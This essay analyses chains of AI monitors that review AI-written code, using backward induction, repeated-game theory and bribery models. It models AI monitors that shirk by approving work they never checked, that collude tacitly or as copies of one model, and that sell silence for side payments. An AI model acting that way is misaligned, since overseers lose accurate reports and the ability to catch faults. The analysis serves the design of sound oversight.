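# Backward induction and collusion in chains of AI monitors

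## Monitoring chains, backward induction and collusion

In a monitoring chain, one agent checks another's work and a further agent checks the checker. Software companies now build such chains from AI systems. For example, an AI agent, called the worker, might write a change to a company's billing code. A reviewer at level 1 of the chain, also an AI system, checks the change and reports any faults. An auditor at level 2, a third AI system, checks the review and reports whether the reviewer examined what it approved. The reviewer and the auditor are both monitors, meaning agents, human or AI, whose task is to check another agent's work and report what they find. The overseer is the person or organisation that sets up the monitors and wants true reports from them. The auditor is the last monitor because nobody checks it. If the overseer adds a monitor at level 3, that one becomes the last monitor.

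Juvenal asked who will guard the guards themselves. Leonid Hurwicz took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), noting that guards for the guards lead to an infinite regress and that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". In a finite chain, nothing checks the last monitor. One worry is that a failure there spreads backwards. If the last monitor has no reason to do its work, the monitor before it can neglect its own without being caught, and so on down to level 1. A separate worry is that the monitors collude by keeping quiet about what they find.

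### Where AI already reviews AI

Overseers add AI levels mainly because people can no longer read everything that AI systems write. At Meta, the average human-submitted code change roughly doubled in size over a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with AI agents responsible for most of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's response, a system called RADAR. It scores each change for risk, passes eligible ones to an AI reviewer, runs automatic tests and then merges the changes that pass. Some changes come from an AI agent, and no human has to look at those at any stage. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reverse its changes a third as often as other changes, and its changes cause production incidents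 a fiftieth as often. Those ratios are weak evidence about the AI reviewer itself, because RADAR selects low-risk changes.

The same trend appears on a smaller scale in public code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 2.8 million GitHub pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the signature of an AI author. An AI had also reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%, and in most of those cases the same product had written and reviewed the code. The quarterly number of AI-written pull requests reviewed by an AI rose from under a hundred at the start of 2025 to roughly 80,000 by the third quarter. The data do not cover human reviews, so humans may also have reviewed many of these changes.

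Most chains still end with a person. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged. The value of that human review is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts human comments per thousand lines of code in open-source AI research projects. By June 2026, the rate on AI-assisted changes had dropped to 36% of its early-2024 level. The rate on changes with no detected AI use had dropped to 46% of its early-2024 level, so AI authorship explains only part of the decline, though some AI use will have escaped detection.

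Chains with several AI stages exist too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a product in which agents look for bugs in parallel and then verify the candidates to filter out false alarms, after which a human decides whether to approve. The verification stage checks only what the agents report, so it misses any bug that none of them mentions. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) describes a longer chain of his own: agents write and test the code, a model from a different family reviews it, and an oversight model checks the evidence. He no longer reads code himself and questions the oversight model about exceptions. The oversight model is close to being the last monitor in practice, because he sees little that it does not report to him.

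### Backward induction in a three-round game

The idea that a problem at the end can spread back to the beginning comes from game theory, where the standard example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing each other's choice. The payoffs below come from a textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 2006). The first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

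| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | −5, 10 |
| **A defects** | 10, −5 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two play three rounds. Both know there will be exactly three, both see the result of each round before the next, and each player's total payoff is the sum over the three rounds. If they cooperate in every round, each earns 15 in total.

Backward induction starts with round 3. Nothing comes after it, so each player considers only the payoffs in the table. If B cooperates, A gets 10 by defecting and 5 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −5 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 5 in either case, and the same holds for B, so both defect and earn 0, whatever happened earlier.

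In round 2, defecting again brings 5 more immediately, so a player would cooperate only to influence round 3. But both players will defect in round 3 whatever happens now. If B promised to cooperate in round 3 in return for A's cooperation now, A would have no reason to believe it, since B will gain 5 by breaking the promise. Nor would a threat by B to defect in round 3 sway A, because B will defect anyway. So both defect in round 2. The same reasoning applies to round 1, where the players know they will both defect in rounds 2 and 3 whatever they do. They defect in all three rounds and finish with 0 each, instead of the 15 each they would have earned by cooperating throughout.

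Backward induction solves a game by finding the best choice at the last move, then at the move before it, and so on to the first. Unravelling is the result in cases like this one, where a failure at the last move spreads to every earlier move because each player foresees the next choice. A game of any length, even three hundred rounds, would unravel in the same way, provided both players know the number of rounds.

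The method leads to a stricter idea of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, where a strategy is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. These strategies can include threats that a player would not want to carry out, as long as the situations that would trigger them never arise. A subgame is whatever remains of the game from a given point onwards. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that the players never reach. The three-round game above has only one, in which both players plan to defect at every point. The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced the concept in 1965, according to Econlib, an online economics library.

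Selten himself doubted that even well-informed players would follow backward induction, though he found no error in it. *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) describes a retailer with shops in twenty towns and one possible competitor in each, who decide in turn whether to enter the market. A competitor who stays out earns 1 and leaves the retailer 5. If the competitor enters, the retailer can share the market, which gives both of them 2, or fight a price war, which gives both of them 0. In the twentieth town there are no later competitors to deter, so the retailer shares. Fighting in the nineteenth would deter nobody either, since everyone knows the retailer will share in the twentieth. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every competitor enters, and the retailer always shares and earns 40. Yet a retailer whose reputation for fighting kept competitors out of the first seventeen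 towns, and who shared the market in the last three, would earn 91.

Observed play partly supports him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games with no set end, except in the final few rounds. The induction requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Both must also stay certain after watching each other cooperate for many rounds, which, according to the induction, a rational player would never do. A small doubt on either side can make early cooperation worthwhile.

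### Shirking, collusion and inability

Suppose a fault in the billing code gets past both monitors. The overseer has two approvals on file and, some weeks later, finds that customers have paid twice. Quite different events may have led to this result.

The reviewer may have shirked, that is, reported without doing the check. Partial shirking is common among people. Anthropic says customers complain that many pull requests get "skims rather than deep reads", and in the survey Kerner reported, 11% of respondents said they mostly check whether AI-generated code runs and passes its tests.

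Alternatively, the monitors may have colluded. Collusion is coordination between agents, agreed or tacit, that defeats the check the overseer wanted. Hurwicz gives a human example in which members of an agency took bribes and gave a percentage to their supervisors, who gave a percentage to their own supervisors. Each transfer was a side payment, which is something of value that one agent gives another in return for silence. Colluding monitors may still investigate carefully, since a supervisor who wants a share of the bribes has a reason to find out exactly how large they were. Two monitors can also collude without discussing it, if each approves the other's work and expects the same leniency in return.

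The remaining possibility is that the reviewer did the work and reported honestly but could not see the fault. Only 18% of respondents in the same survey said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider impact. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb cite research in which AI reviews were weak or commented on things that were not in the code. When one product both writes and reviews code, the reviewer may also miss the same faults as the author, although tools with the same name do not always run on the same model.

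Monitors that shirk and monitors that cannot recognise a fault need different remedies. A large reward for every fault found should motivate a shirking monitor, and it may exceed a side payment. It does not help a monitor that cannot recognise the fault. That monitor needs better information, or has to be replaced by one with different abilities. The backward-induction argument covers only shirking, so an overseer who learns that a chain of AI reviewers keeps missing faults cannot yet conclude that the chain unravelled. The overseer would first have to check what each monitor read and whether it reported what it found.

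### What counts as an incentive for an AI system

Economic models of shirking assume a worker who dislikes effort and wants to be paid. An AI reviewer earns no wage and, as far as anyone knows, does not get tired. Anthropic's review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, but the customer pays. So saying that an AI monitor has an incentive to skip the check is shorthand that can mean several things.

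It may refer to reward in training. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the score depends only on the verdict, and verdicts score equally well whether or not the model reads the code, training does not favour reading it. If the developers also penalise long answers, training favours skipping the code. This scoring happens before the model is deployed, and there may be no score when it reviews a customer's code.

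Goals stated in a model's instructions can also create incentives. An overseer who tells a monitor to clear the queue by noon gives it a reason to hurry, to the extent that the model follows instructions. Rules built into the surrounding system can counteract such incentives. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's AI reviewer can accept a change automatically only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change falls into a category that Meta regards as safe.

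Finally, training leaves a model with dispositions, such as a habit of thoroughness or a tendency to agree with whatever text it has just read. These can affect what it does even when no reward is at stake and its instructions don't cover the situation. A last monitor with a settled habit of checking will check even though nobody watches it, and a level 1 monitor with a habit of agreeing may approve bad code even though level 2 is watching closely. So whether the last AI monitor "has no reason to check" depends on how its developers trained it and what its overseer told it to do, and can't be inferred from its position in the chain alone.

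### How a chain differs from a repeated game

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet in every round. A player who cooperates in round 1 hopes the other will return the favour in round 2, and a player who defects risks retaliation. In a monitoring chain, each level is a different player and may move only once. After level 1 files its report, it has no later turn in which to reward or punish anyone.

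Detection links the levels, because the reviewer has a reason to read the billing code if it expects the auditor to catch an unfounded approval and if being caught has consequences. Backward induction still applies, since the value of level 1's effort depends on what level 2 will do. But findings about retaliation and reputation in repeated games do not automatically carry over, nor do results from experiments in which language models repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma against one partner. A monitor that shirks also hurts the overseer and may leave the other monitors no worse off, whereas a player who defects in the dilemma hurts the other player.

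The difference shrinks if an overseer uses the same chain repeatedly. Meta's system handles more than 25,000 changes a day. One of its AI agents works from stored prompts, each for a particular type of change. A prompt's changes can skip human review only if the prompt has caused no production incident in the past 60 days and engineers have seldom reversed its results. A failure therefore has later consequences for the worker. The same would be true of a monitor if its overseer kept a similar record of its reviews and retrained or replaced it when the record was poor, provided that the monitor's training or instructions made it respond to that prospect.

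## The argument that a chain of monitors unravels

A small model shows how a failure at the end of a chain would spread. Suppose the billing-code chain has three monitors: a reviewer at level 1, an auditor at level 2, and a second auditor at level 3. Each chooses once whether to check or shirk. If the previous monitor shirked, a monitor that checks has a 0.5 probability of noticing, and it always reports what it notices, since nobody in this model can bribe it to stay silent. A monitor loses 2 if it checks and 20 if the next level catches it shirking. The monitors have no other gains or losses. The units are arbitrary, and for an AI system they could be points of training score.

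A monitor's average result depends on its own choice and on the next level's:

| | Next level checks | Next level shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor checks** | −2 | −2 |
| **Monitor shirks** | −10 | 0 |

The −10 is the penalty of 20 multiplied by the 0.5 chance of detection. If the next level checks with probability p, a monitor loses 10p on average by shirking and 2 by checking, so it checks only if p is at least 0.2. In general, the threshold is the loss from checking divided by the product of the detection probability and the penalty, here 2/(0.5 × 20).

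Level 3 is the last level, so it faces a probability of 0 and saves 2 by shirking. Level 2 foresees this, and since it also faces a probability of 0, it shirks too. Level 1 foresees that level 2 will shirk and does the same. The overseer receives three approvals of code that no monitor has examined.

Adding a level 4 does not help, because no one would check level 4, and the same reasoning would then apply to each level below it. Raising the penalty from 20 to 200 does not help either, because it lowers the threshold only to 0.02, which is still above 0. But the result depends on how often the last level checks. With the penalty at 20, if level 3 checked a quarter of its cases for some other reason, level 2 would do better to check every time, and so would level 1. If level 3 checked only 15%, both would shirk.

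The argument rests on five premises:

1. The end of the chain is fixed, and the monitors know where it is.
2. Checking costs the monitor something.
3. A monitor's only reason to check is that the next level might catch it shirking.
4. Monitors foresee what later monitors will do.
5. Each monitor chooses separately, taking the other monitors' choices as given.

### The end, the cost and the motive

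Premise 1 is fragile in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the chain of monitors, doubt about the number of levels must be larger to have an effect. Suppose level 3 thinks there is a 5% chance that a level 4 exists and will check. Its expected loss from shirking is then 0.5, which is still less than the 2 it loses by checking. Level 3's choice changes only when it thinks the chance is at least 20%. An overseer might create that much doubt by randomising the number of levels.

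Premise 2 needs only a cost above zero. If a check cost 0.01, the threshold would be 0.001, and level 3 would still fall short of it. If checking cost nothing, level 3 would do equally well whether or not it checked, and the model would make no prediction. For an AI monitor, a training penalty on long answers could supply the cost. The size of the cost matters in practice because even a weak habit of thoroughness would outweigh a cost of 0.01, and the monitor would check.

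An overseer might try to remove premise 3 by paying monitors for each shirker they catch. In a chain with only levels 1 and 2, suppose level 2 earns 10 for catching level 1. If level 1 always shirked, level 2 would gain 3 on average by checking (0.5 × 10, minus 2), but level 1 would then do better to check. If level 1 always checked, level 2 would find nothing, lose 2 each time and stop. In the only equilibrium, level 2 checks 20% of the time and level 1 shirks 40% of the time, just often enough for level 2's expected reward to offset its effort. With a reward of 100, level 1 would shirk only 4% of the time. So rewards can prevent complete unravelling, but in this model they motivate level 2 only as long as level 1 sometimes shirks.

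Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, describe the same problem among co-workers and propose a solution. Two people share a project that is certain to succeed if both work but may fail if either shirks. The employer pays each a wage, plus a bonus for proving that the other shirked, but only if the project succeeds. A worker who expects the other to shirk then does best to work and watch, because working makes the bonus more likely. If the bonus is large enough and the wage is slightly above the minimum, shirking is never the best choice, so both work and neither has to watch the other. If the employer paid the bonus even when the project failed, a worker could shirk and still collect it.

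This scheme relies on a wage tied to the result, which gives each worker a reason to make an effort even when nobody is watching. It does not transfer directly to a monitoring chain, because the overseer of the billing code learns the result only when customers complain, perhaps weeks later. If the monitors' scores depended on those complaints, they would have a reason to check even without the next level, so premise 3 would no longer hold.

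### A small chance that a player is honest

The best-known reply to unravelling in repeated games is that players may be unsure what kind of opponent they face. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) models two players, Row and Column, who play a known number of rounds. Row is almost certainly self-interested, but Column thinks there is a small probability, q, that Row can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying Column's previous move.

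An ordinary Row now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If Row defects when a tit-for-tat player would have cooperated, Column learns that Row is ordinary. The usual backward induction then applies, and both defect for the rest of the game. Row therefore gets a high payoff from defecting in at most one round and earns nothing after that.

The payoffs from the three-round game above show how long this can restrain Row. Dividing them by 5 gives 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Suppose n rounds remain and Column has just cooperated.

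- If Row defects, it earns at most 2 over the rest of the game.
- If Row cooperates, it earns at least −1 in this round. In the rounds after that, it earns at least q(n − 2) − 5 in total.

The second bound comes from a strategy always open to Column, which is to cooperate until Row defects. With probability q this earns Column 1 in every remaining round, so Column's expected payoff is at least about q per round. By playing tit-for-tat, Row can keep its own total within a fixed distance of Column's. Comparing the two totals shows that Row cooperates whenever more than (8 + 2q)/q rounds remain, which is 82 rounds when q is 0.1 and 802 when q is 0.01. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has a ceiling that does not depend on the length of the game, so in a very long game the players cooperate in nearly every round. Kreps and his co-authors say their bounds are loose, so cooperation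 may last much closer to the end.

Cooperation can continue even if Column knows that Row is ordinary. As long as Row is not sure that Column knows, Row keeps imitating tit-for-tat, and Column goes along with it because both gain. The theory has some experimental support. Andreoni and Miller tested it directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted play well.

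The effect is much weaker in a chain where each monitor moves once. Suppose each monitor independently has a 5% chance of being honest, meaning that it always checks. Level 3 then checks with probability 0.05. An ordinary monitor at level 2 expects to lose 0.5 by shirking and 2 by checking, so it shirks. Level 2 therefore also checks with probability 0.05, and level 1 faces the same choice. Unless the overseer reuses the same monitors and keeps a record of their work, an ordinary monitor gains nothing by imitating an honest one, because it has no later move in which to benefit from a good reputation. Lengthening the chain doesn't help either. The chance of honesty still has to reach 0.2, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma any positive q is enough if the game is long enough. At 0.25, an ordinary monitor at level 2 expects to lose 2.5 by shirking, so it checks, and level 1 does too.

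The kind of honesty also matters. Kreps and colleagues consider a player who might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative partner. If only one of the two players might be like this, both defect throughout. Such a player wants to cooperate only with someone who is cooperating, and the other player will certainly defect in the last round. Similarly, a last monitor that checks only when it believes the other monitors are checking protects the chain less than one that checks regardless.

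### When the last stage has more than one equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma unravels partly because its last round has only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that many other games, if repeated often enough, have equilibria that come close to any average payoffs that are feasible and give each player at least what that player could secure alone. The conditions are weak, and the main one is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game.

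For example, suppose the players finish the three-round prisoner's dilemma and then decide whether to renew their contract. If both renew, each earns 6. If only one tries to renew, that player loses 1 and the other gets nothing. If neither does, both get nothing. Both renewing and both refusing are equilibria, because neither player gains by changing course alone. The players can therefore agree to renew only if both have cooperated in all three rounds. Defecting in round 3 would then gain a player 5 but forfeit the 6 from renewal. The threat to refuse renewal is credible because, if one player refuses, the other does best to refuse too.

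Benoît and Krishna's *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998) treats any repeated game as a series of rounds followed by an "end-game". Cooperation can survive if the end-game has several equilibria that differ enough to serve as a reward and a punishment. The end-game only has to prevent unravelling in the final rounds, since in earlier rounds the players can punish each other within the game itself. It can therefore be short and have small stakes compared with the rest of the game. Smith's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (1995) weakens the condition on payoffs. It is enough for one player to have two equilibrium payoffs at the start, if rewarding and punishing that player makes it possible to create two for the next player, and so on.

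The running example does not meet even this weaker condition. Level 3 does better by shirking whatever the others do, so only one outcome is possible. An overseer could change that by replacing level 3 with two auditors that check each other as well as level 2. Suppose a single check covers both tasks and reduces the auditor's payoff by 2, with the same detection probability and penalty as before. If one auditor checks with probability at least 0.2, the other has a reason to check as well. There are then two equilibria in which the auditors act alike, one where both check and one where both shirk. When they check, the rest of the chain has a reason to check too.

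This arrangement has two weaknesses. The auditors prefer the equilibrium in which both shirk, since each then gets 0 instead of −2. The arrangement also requires them to work at the same time. If one auditor checks the other's work after it is finished, the second auditor is again a last monitor, and the original argument applies.

Benoît and Krishna also cover players who accept slightly less than the best result available. In the running example, only level 3 would need to accept less, giving up 2 by checking. Once it checks, levels 2 and 1 each gain 8 by checking.

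### Whether rational players must reason backwards

Some critics reject the reasoning itself. Their usual example is the centipede game, in which two players, Ann and Bob, take turns to stop the game or continue it. A version with four moves has these payoffs:

| Outcome | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
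| Bob stops at move 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 5 |

At move 4 Bob prefers 6 to 5 and stops. At move 3 Ann foresees this and stops, taking 4 instead of 3. The same reasoning leads Bob to stop at move 2 and Ann at move 1, although both would have done better by reaching the end.

The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that, in games where players can see all earlier moves, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome. Critics object that the backward-induction argument undermines itself. Ann stops because of what Bob would do if she continued. But if she continued, Bob would see her do something that a rational player supposedly never does. He could no longer assume she was rational, so the prediction of his reply would lose its basis. The philosopher Philip Pettit and the economist Robert Sugden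 made this objection in 1989, and the economist Ken Binmore had questioned backward induction in 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore argued that rational players would not necessarily keep to the backward-induction plan after someone had departed from it.

Aumann thinks the objection is unsound, and his *On the Centipede Game* (1998) gives a proof for this game that avoids it by not relying on what anyone would do at points that play never reaches. The proof assumes it is common knowledge that players choose rationally at every point they actually reach. If the latest point that play could reach under this assumption came after move 1, the player who moved just before it would have known that the game would go no further, and would have earned more by stopping. That player's choice to continue would have been irrational, so the latest point must be move 1.

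Part of the dispute is about the meaning of words. In *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2016), Halpern examines a proof by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that appears to contradict Aumann's. Stalnaker and Aumann differ mainly in how they interpret the phrase "if the player were to reach this point", and both results are correct under suitable assumptions. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore concedes that Aumann's claim can be justified if "knowledge" is suitably reinterpreted.

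For monitoring chains, much of this disagreement turns out not to matter. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, study games in which each player moves once. They show that players need to know only about the rationality of those who move after them. With three monitors, this means that:

- level 3 is rational;
- level 2 is rational and knows that level 3 is;
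- level 1 is rational, and knows that level 2 is rational and that level 2 knows level 3 is.

Balkenborg and Winter call this forward knowledge of rationality, and prove that no weaker condition on knowledge and rationality guarantees the backward induction outcome in all games with a given order of moves. Their theorem assumes that players see earlier moves, but level 2 cannot tell whether level 1 shirked until it checks. The reasoning still works in the running example because level 3's best choice does not depend on earlier moves.

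The contradictions critics found may come from assumptions about players who have already moved. If level 2 is surprised to learn that level 1 did a careful review, it may conclude that level 1 was irrational or misjudged the later monitors. If the monitors are unrelated, level 2 learns little about level 3 from either conclusion, so it still has no reason to check.

Experiments can test whether AI monitors look ahead in this way. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language models played a donation game in which no two agents meet twice. A donor can give up some of its own payoff to give a partner a larger benefit. If the last round is known, self-interested players never donate in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even if everyone can see every past choice. The same is true of an endless game in which only the two agents involved see the donor's choice. There,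 the older chat model GPT-4o mini still donated 36% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never did. Across the experiments, reasoning models followed the incentives more closely, donating when their reputation made it worthwhile and holding back otherwise. Premise 4 is therefore likely to fit strong reasoning models better than older chat models.

### Copies of one model

An overseer may use the same model at every level. Copies given similar instructions will often make the same choice, which puts premise 5 in doubt. A copy at level 2 might treat its own decision as evidence about what the copy at level 3 will do. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should, because some judge a choice only by what it causes while others also consider what it is evidence of.

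In the prisoner's dilemma, treating your own choice as evidence of the other player's favours cooperation. Two copies that expect to choose alike will cooperate, because each gets 15 if both cooperate for three rounds and 0 if both defect. In the running example, the same reasoning favours shirking. Each monitor gets −2 if all three check, but 0 if all three shirk, because then nobody catches anyone. Linking the monitors' choices helps them do what is best for them as a group, which here is to shirk, so it does not prevent the failure.

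The answer changes if the copies care about the result. Suppose each monitor gains 1 for every level that checks, including its own. A monitor choosing separately at level 3 would lose 2 and gain 1 by checking, so it would shirk, and the chain would unravel as before. Three copies that expected to choose alike would check, because each would get 1 (3 minus 2) if they all checked and 0 if they all shirked.

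How the choices are linked also matters. A shared random signal could link them by assigning each player an action. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes that players with such a signal still defect in every round when the number of rounds is known, if each follows the signal only when doing so is in its own interest. In the chain, the last monitor would likewise ignore a signal to check.

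A rule that a player cannot vary from round to round is more effective. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies players who must use the same rule throughout, although it may include an element of chance. Suppose the rule is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. A player can follow it with any probability, but the probability must be the same in every round. A player who wants to defect more often in the last round must then also defect more often in the earlier ones. Following the rule all the time is an equilibrium if

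(H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R),

where H is the number of rounds, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P is the payoff from mutual defection and T is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator. In the three-round game above, R is 5, P is 0 and T is 10, so both sides equal 10. A game that unravels when players can plan each round separately is just long enough to sustain cooperation when they cannot.

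Seven is about a single player with several moves, so its result is only an analogy for copies of a model. The analogy fits best when the copies cannot tell which level they occupy. If a copy learns from its instructions that it is the last monitor, it can follow the rule "check unless nobody checks you" and not check, which makes the last move a separate decision again.

Copies can also infer one another's character from their own, which unrelated monitors cannot do. Suppose again that a monitor has a 25% chance of being honest. If each monitor's honesty is independent, levels 1 and 2 always check, because the chance that level 3 is honest is enough to keep even an ordinary level 2 from shirking. If all three are copies, either all are honest or none is. An ordinary level 2 can then infer that level 3 is ordinary too, so it shirks. The overseer gets three checks 25% of the time and none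 otherwise. This assumes that a model can predict its own behaviour in a different role, which may not be true.

Pettit and Sugden's objection is stronger in this case. If level 1 and level 3 are copies of the same model, and level 2 sees signs that level 1 reviewed carefully, the surprise is also evidence about level 3. It may raise level 2's estimate of the probability that level 3 will check from 0 to above 0.2. Signs of carelessness at level 1 would have the opposite effect.

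### Which premises the conclusion needs

The running example does not need premise 5, because copies that choose together also shirk. The premise matters only when monitors care enough about the result to prefer checking together.

The argument needs only a weak form of premise 4, because learning can replace foresight. Suppose the developer trains a separate model for each level, using the costs and penalties above as scores, and all three begin by checking. Level 3 scores better whenever it skips a check, so training gradually makes it shirk. Once level 3 checks fewer than one case in five, level 2 also scores better by shirking, and later the same happens to level 1. The chain unravels even though no monitor has predicted anything. But if the monitors neither foresee the later levels' choices nor adapt to them, a failure at the last level does not spread to the earlier ones.

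The conclusion depends on premises 1, 2 and 3, because together they give the last monitor a reason to shirk. The argument fails at its first step if the last monitor thinks it at least 20% likely that another level will follow and check, if checking takes it no effort and it is even slightly inclined to check, or if it has some other motive to check worth at least 2. These conditions need not hold at every level. With the numbers used here, every earlier monitor has a reason to check if the last one reliably checks one case in five.

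## When monitors can pay each other to stay silent

In the three-monitor example, a monitor that notices shirking always reports it. Suppose the auditor at level 2 discovers that the reviewer never opened the billing code, and the reviewer offers it a bribe to keep quiet. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, by Bruno Strulovici (2021), studies chains in which this can happen at every level. It proves that if monitors care only about their own payoffs and sometimes miss wrongdoing, no limited set of rewards can get them to investigate, report truthfully and avoid bribery. The result holds even for an endless chain, which has no last monitor.

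### The rounds and the four strategies

The chain starts with an agent who may do something wrong. In the billing example, the worker might submit a change that it knows to be faulty. The game then runs as follows:

1. Level 1 decides whether to investigate the worker, at a cost of c. If the worker is guilty, an investigation finds proof with probability λ.
2. Level 1 either accuses the worker or announces that it found nothing. It can make an accusation without having any proof.
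3. If level 1 announces that it found nothing, the game ends. If it makes an accusation, level 2 decides whether to investigate level 1, and then either accuses it of having had no proof or ends the game. An accusation by level 2 brings in level 3, and so on.

A monitor earns a reward R for making an accusation, and the agent it accuses suffers a punishment P. The punishment stands even if the accusation later proves unfounded. R and P can differ between levels. A monitor that finds proof can offer to hide it in return for a side payment, or bribe, from the guilty agent.

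If we ignore bribes for now, a monitor has four strategies. Their payoffs depend on three probabilities: g is the chance that the agent under investigation is guilty, b is the chance that the next monitor investigates truthfully, and d is the chance that the next monitor makes an accusation whatever it finds.

| Strategy | What the monitor does | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate truthfully | Investigates, and accuses only with proof | λg(R − dP) − c |
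| Accuse blindly | Accuses without investigating | R − (λb + d)P |
| Switch | Investigates, and accuses whatever it finds | λg(R − dP) − c + (1 − λg)(R − (λb + d)P) |
| Close the case | Announces that it found nothing, without investigating | 0 |

A truthful investigator can still lose P if the next monitor accuses everyone. A blind accuser runs the same risk, and can also be caught if the next monitor investigates. When there is proof, switching gives the same result as truthful investigation, and when there is none, it gives the result of blind accusation minus the cost of investigating.

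Suppose that c = 1, λ = 0.5, R = 10, P = 20, g = b = 0.5 and d = 0. Truthful investigation then earns 1.5 on average, blind accusation 5, switching 5.25 and closing the case 0. The monitor does best by switching, so it accuses the worker in every case and the overseer learns nothing from the accusation. The same thing happens whenever blind accusation earns more than 0, because blind accusation then beats closing the case, and switching beats truthful investigation. In this example, the overseer could prevent it by raising P to at least 40.

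### When silence is worth buying

Raising the punishment creates a new problem. Suppose level 2 has proof that level 1 made an unfounded accusation. If level 2 reports this, it gains its reward, R₂, and level 1 loses P₁. Level 2 also risks an unfounded accusation from level 3, which would cost it P₂ and which has probability a. If level 2 hides the proof, the game ends and none of these gains or losses occur. The two monitors are therefore jointly better off hiding the proof unless

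R₂ ≥ P₁ + aP₂.

The reward for an accusation has to cover the punishment of the accused, plus the monitor's own expected punishment from an unfounded accusation. If it falls short, some payment for silence will leave both monitors better off. With a punishment of 20, a reward of 10 and no risk from level 3, both gain from any payment between 10 and 20. If the overseer raises the punishment to 40, level 1 will pay up to 40. A harsher punishment could only help the overseer in the earlier model, but here it also raises the bribe that a guilty monitor is willing to pay, so the overseer has to raise the next monitor's reward too.

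The monitors' bargaining power determines how they split the gain. If level 2 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will demand a bribe as large as the punishment, leaving level 1 no better off than if it had been reported. Such bribery might still deter wrongdoing, but monitors would sell their silence whenever they had proof, so the overseer would never learn of their discoveries and any accusation it received would be unfounded. The theorem covers only equilibria without bribery, which require the condition above to hold at every level. The condition also assumes that the briber knows the monitor's reward, and Ortner and Chassang show that hiding the reward can weaken bribery.

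### Why rewards have to keep growing

The next step in the proof resembles the backward induction in the earlier sections. Suppose level 5 never investigates truthfully. It may close the case or accuse level 4 blindly, but its choice does not depend on whether level 4 had proof. Level 4 can then skip its own investigation without extra risk and save c. The same reasoning applies to level 3, and so on back to level 1. Truthful investigation at any level therefore requires some truthful investigation at every later level.

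That requirement makes rewards grow from one monitor to the next. If a monitor has some chance of getting away with an unfounded accusation, its punishment must be larger than its reward to deter blind accusation. The next monitor's reward must be at least as large as that punishment, or it would accept a bribe. But the larger reward also tempts the next monitor more to accuse blindly, so its own punishment must be even larger. In the example above, where the next monitor catches a quarter of unfounded accusations, a reward of 10 requires a punishment of 40. The next monitor's reward must then be at least 40, and if the monitor after it also catches a quarter, that monitor's reward must be at least 160.

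Rewards can grow more slowly if monitors often accuse blindly, because blind accusations also punish those who deserve it. Strulovici derives a minimum rate of growth that applies in every case. Take a cost of 1, a detection probability of 0.5 and a cap of 20 on rewards:

- A monitor that accuses blindly saves the cost of 1. To outweigh that saving, the next monitor must sometimes investigate truthfully. The punishment cannot exceed 20, since the next monitor's reward has to cover it, so the next monitor must investigate truthfully in at least one case in 20.
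- Those investigations miss half of all unfounded accusations. An unfounded accuser therefore escapes at least 2.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.5).
- Since the accuser loses P at most 97.5% of the time, P must be at least R/0.975. The next reward must be at least as large, so rewards grow by at least 2.6% a level.

In general, if M is the cap on rewards, each reward must be at least G times the one before, where

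G = 1/(λc/M + 1 − c/M).

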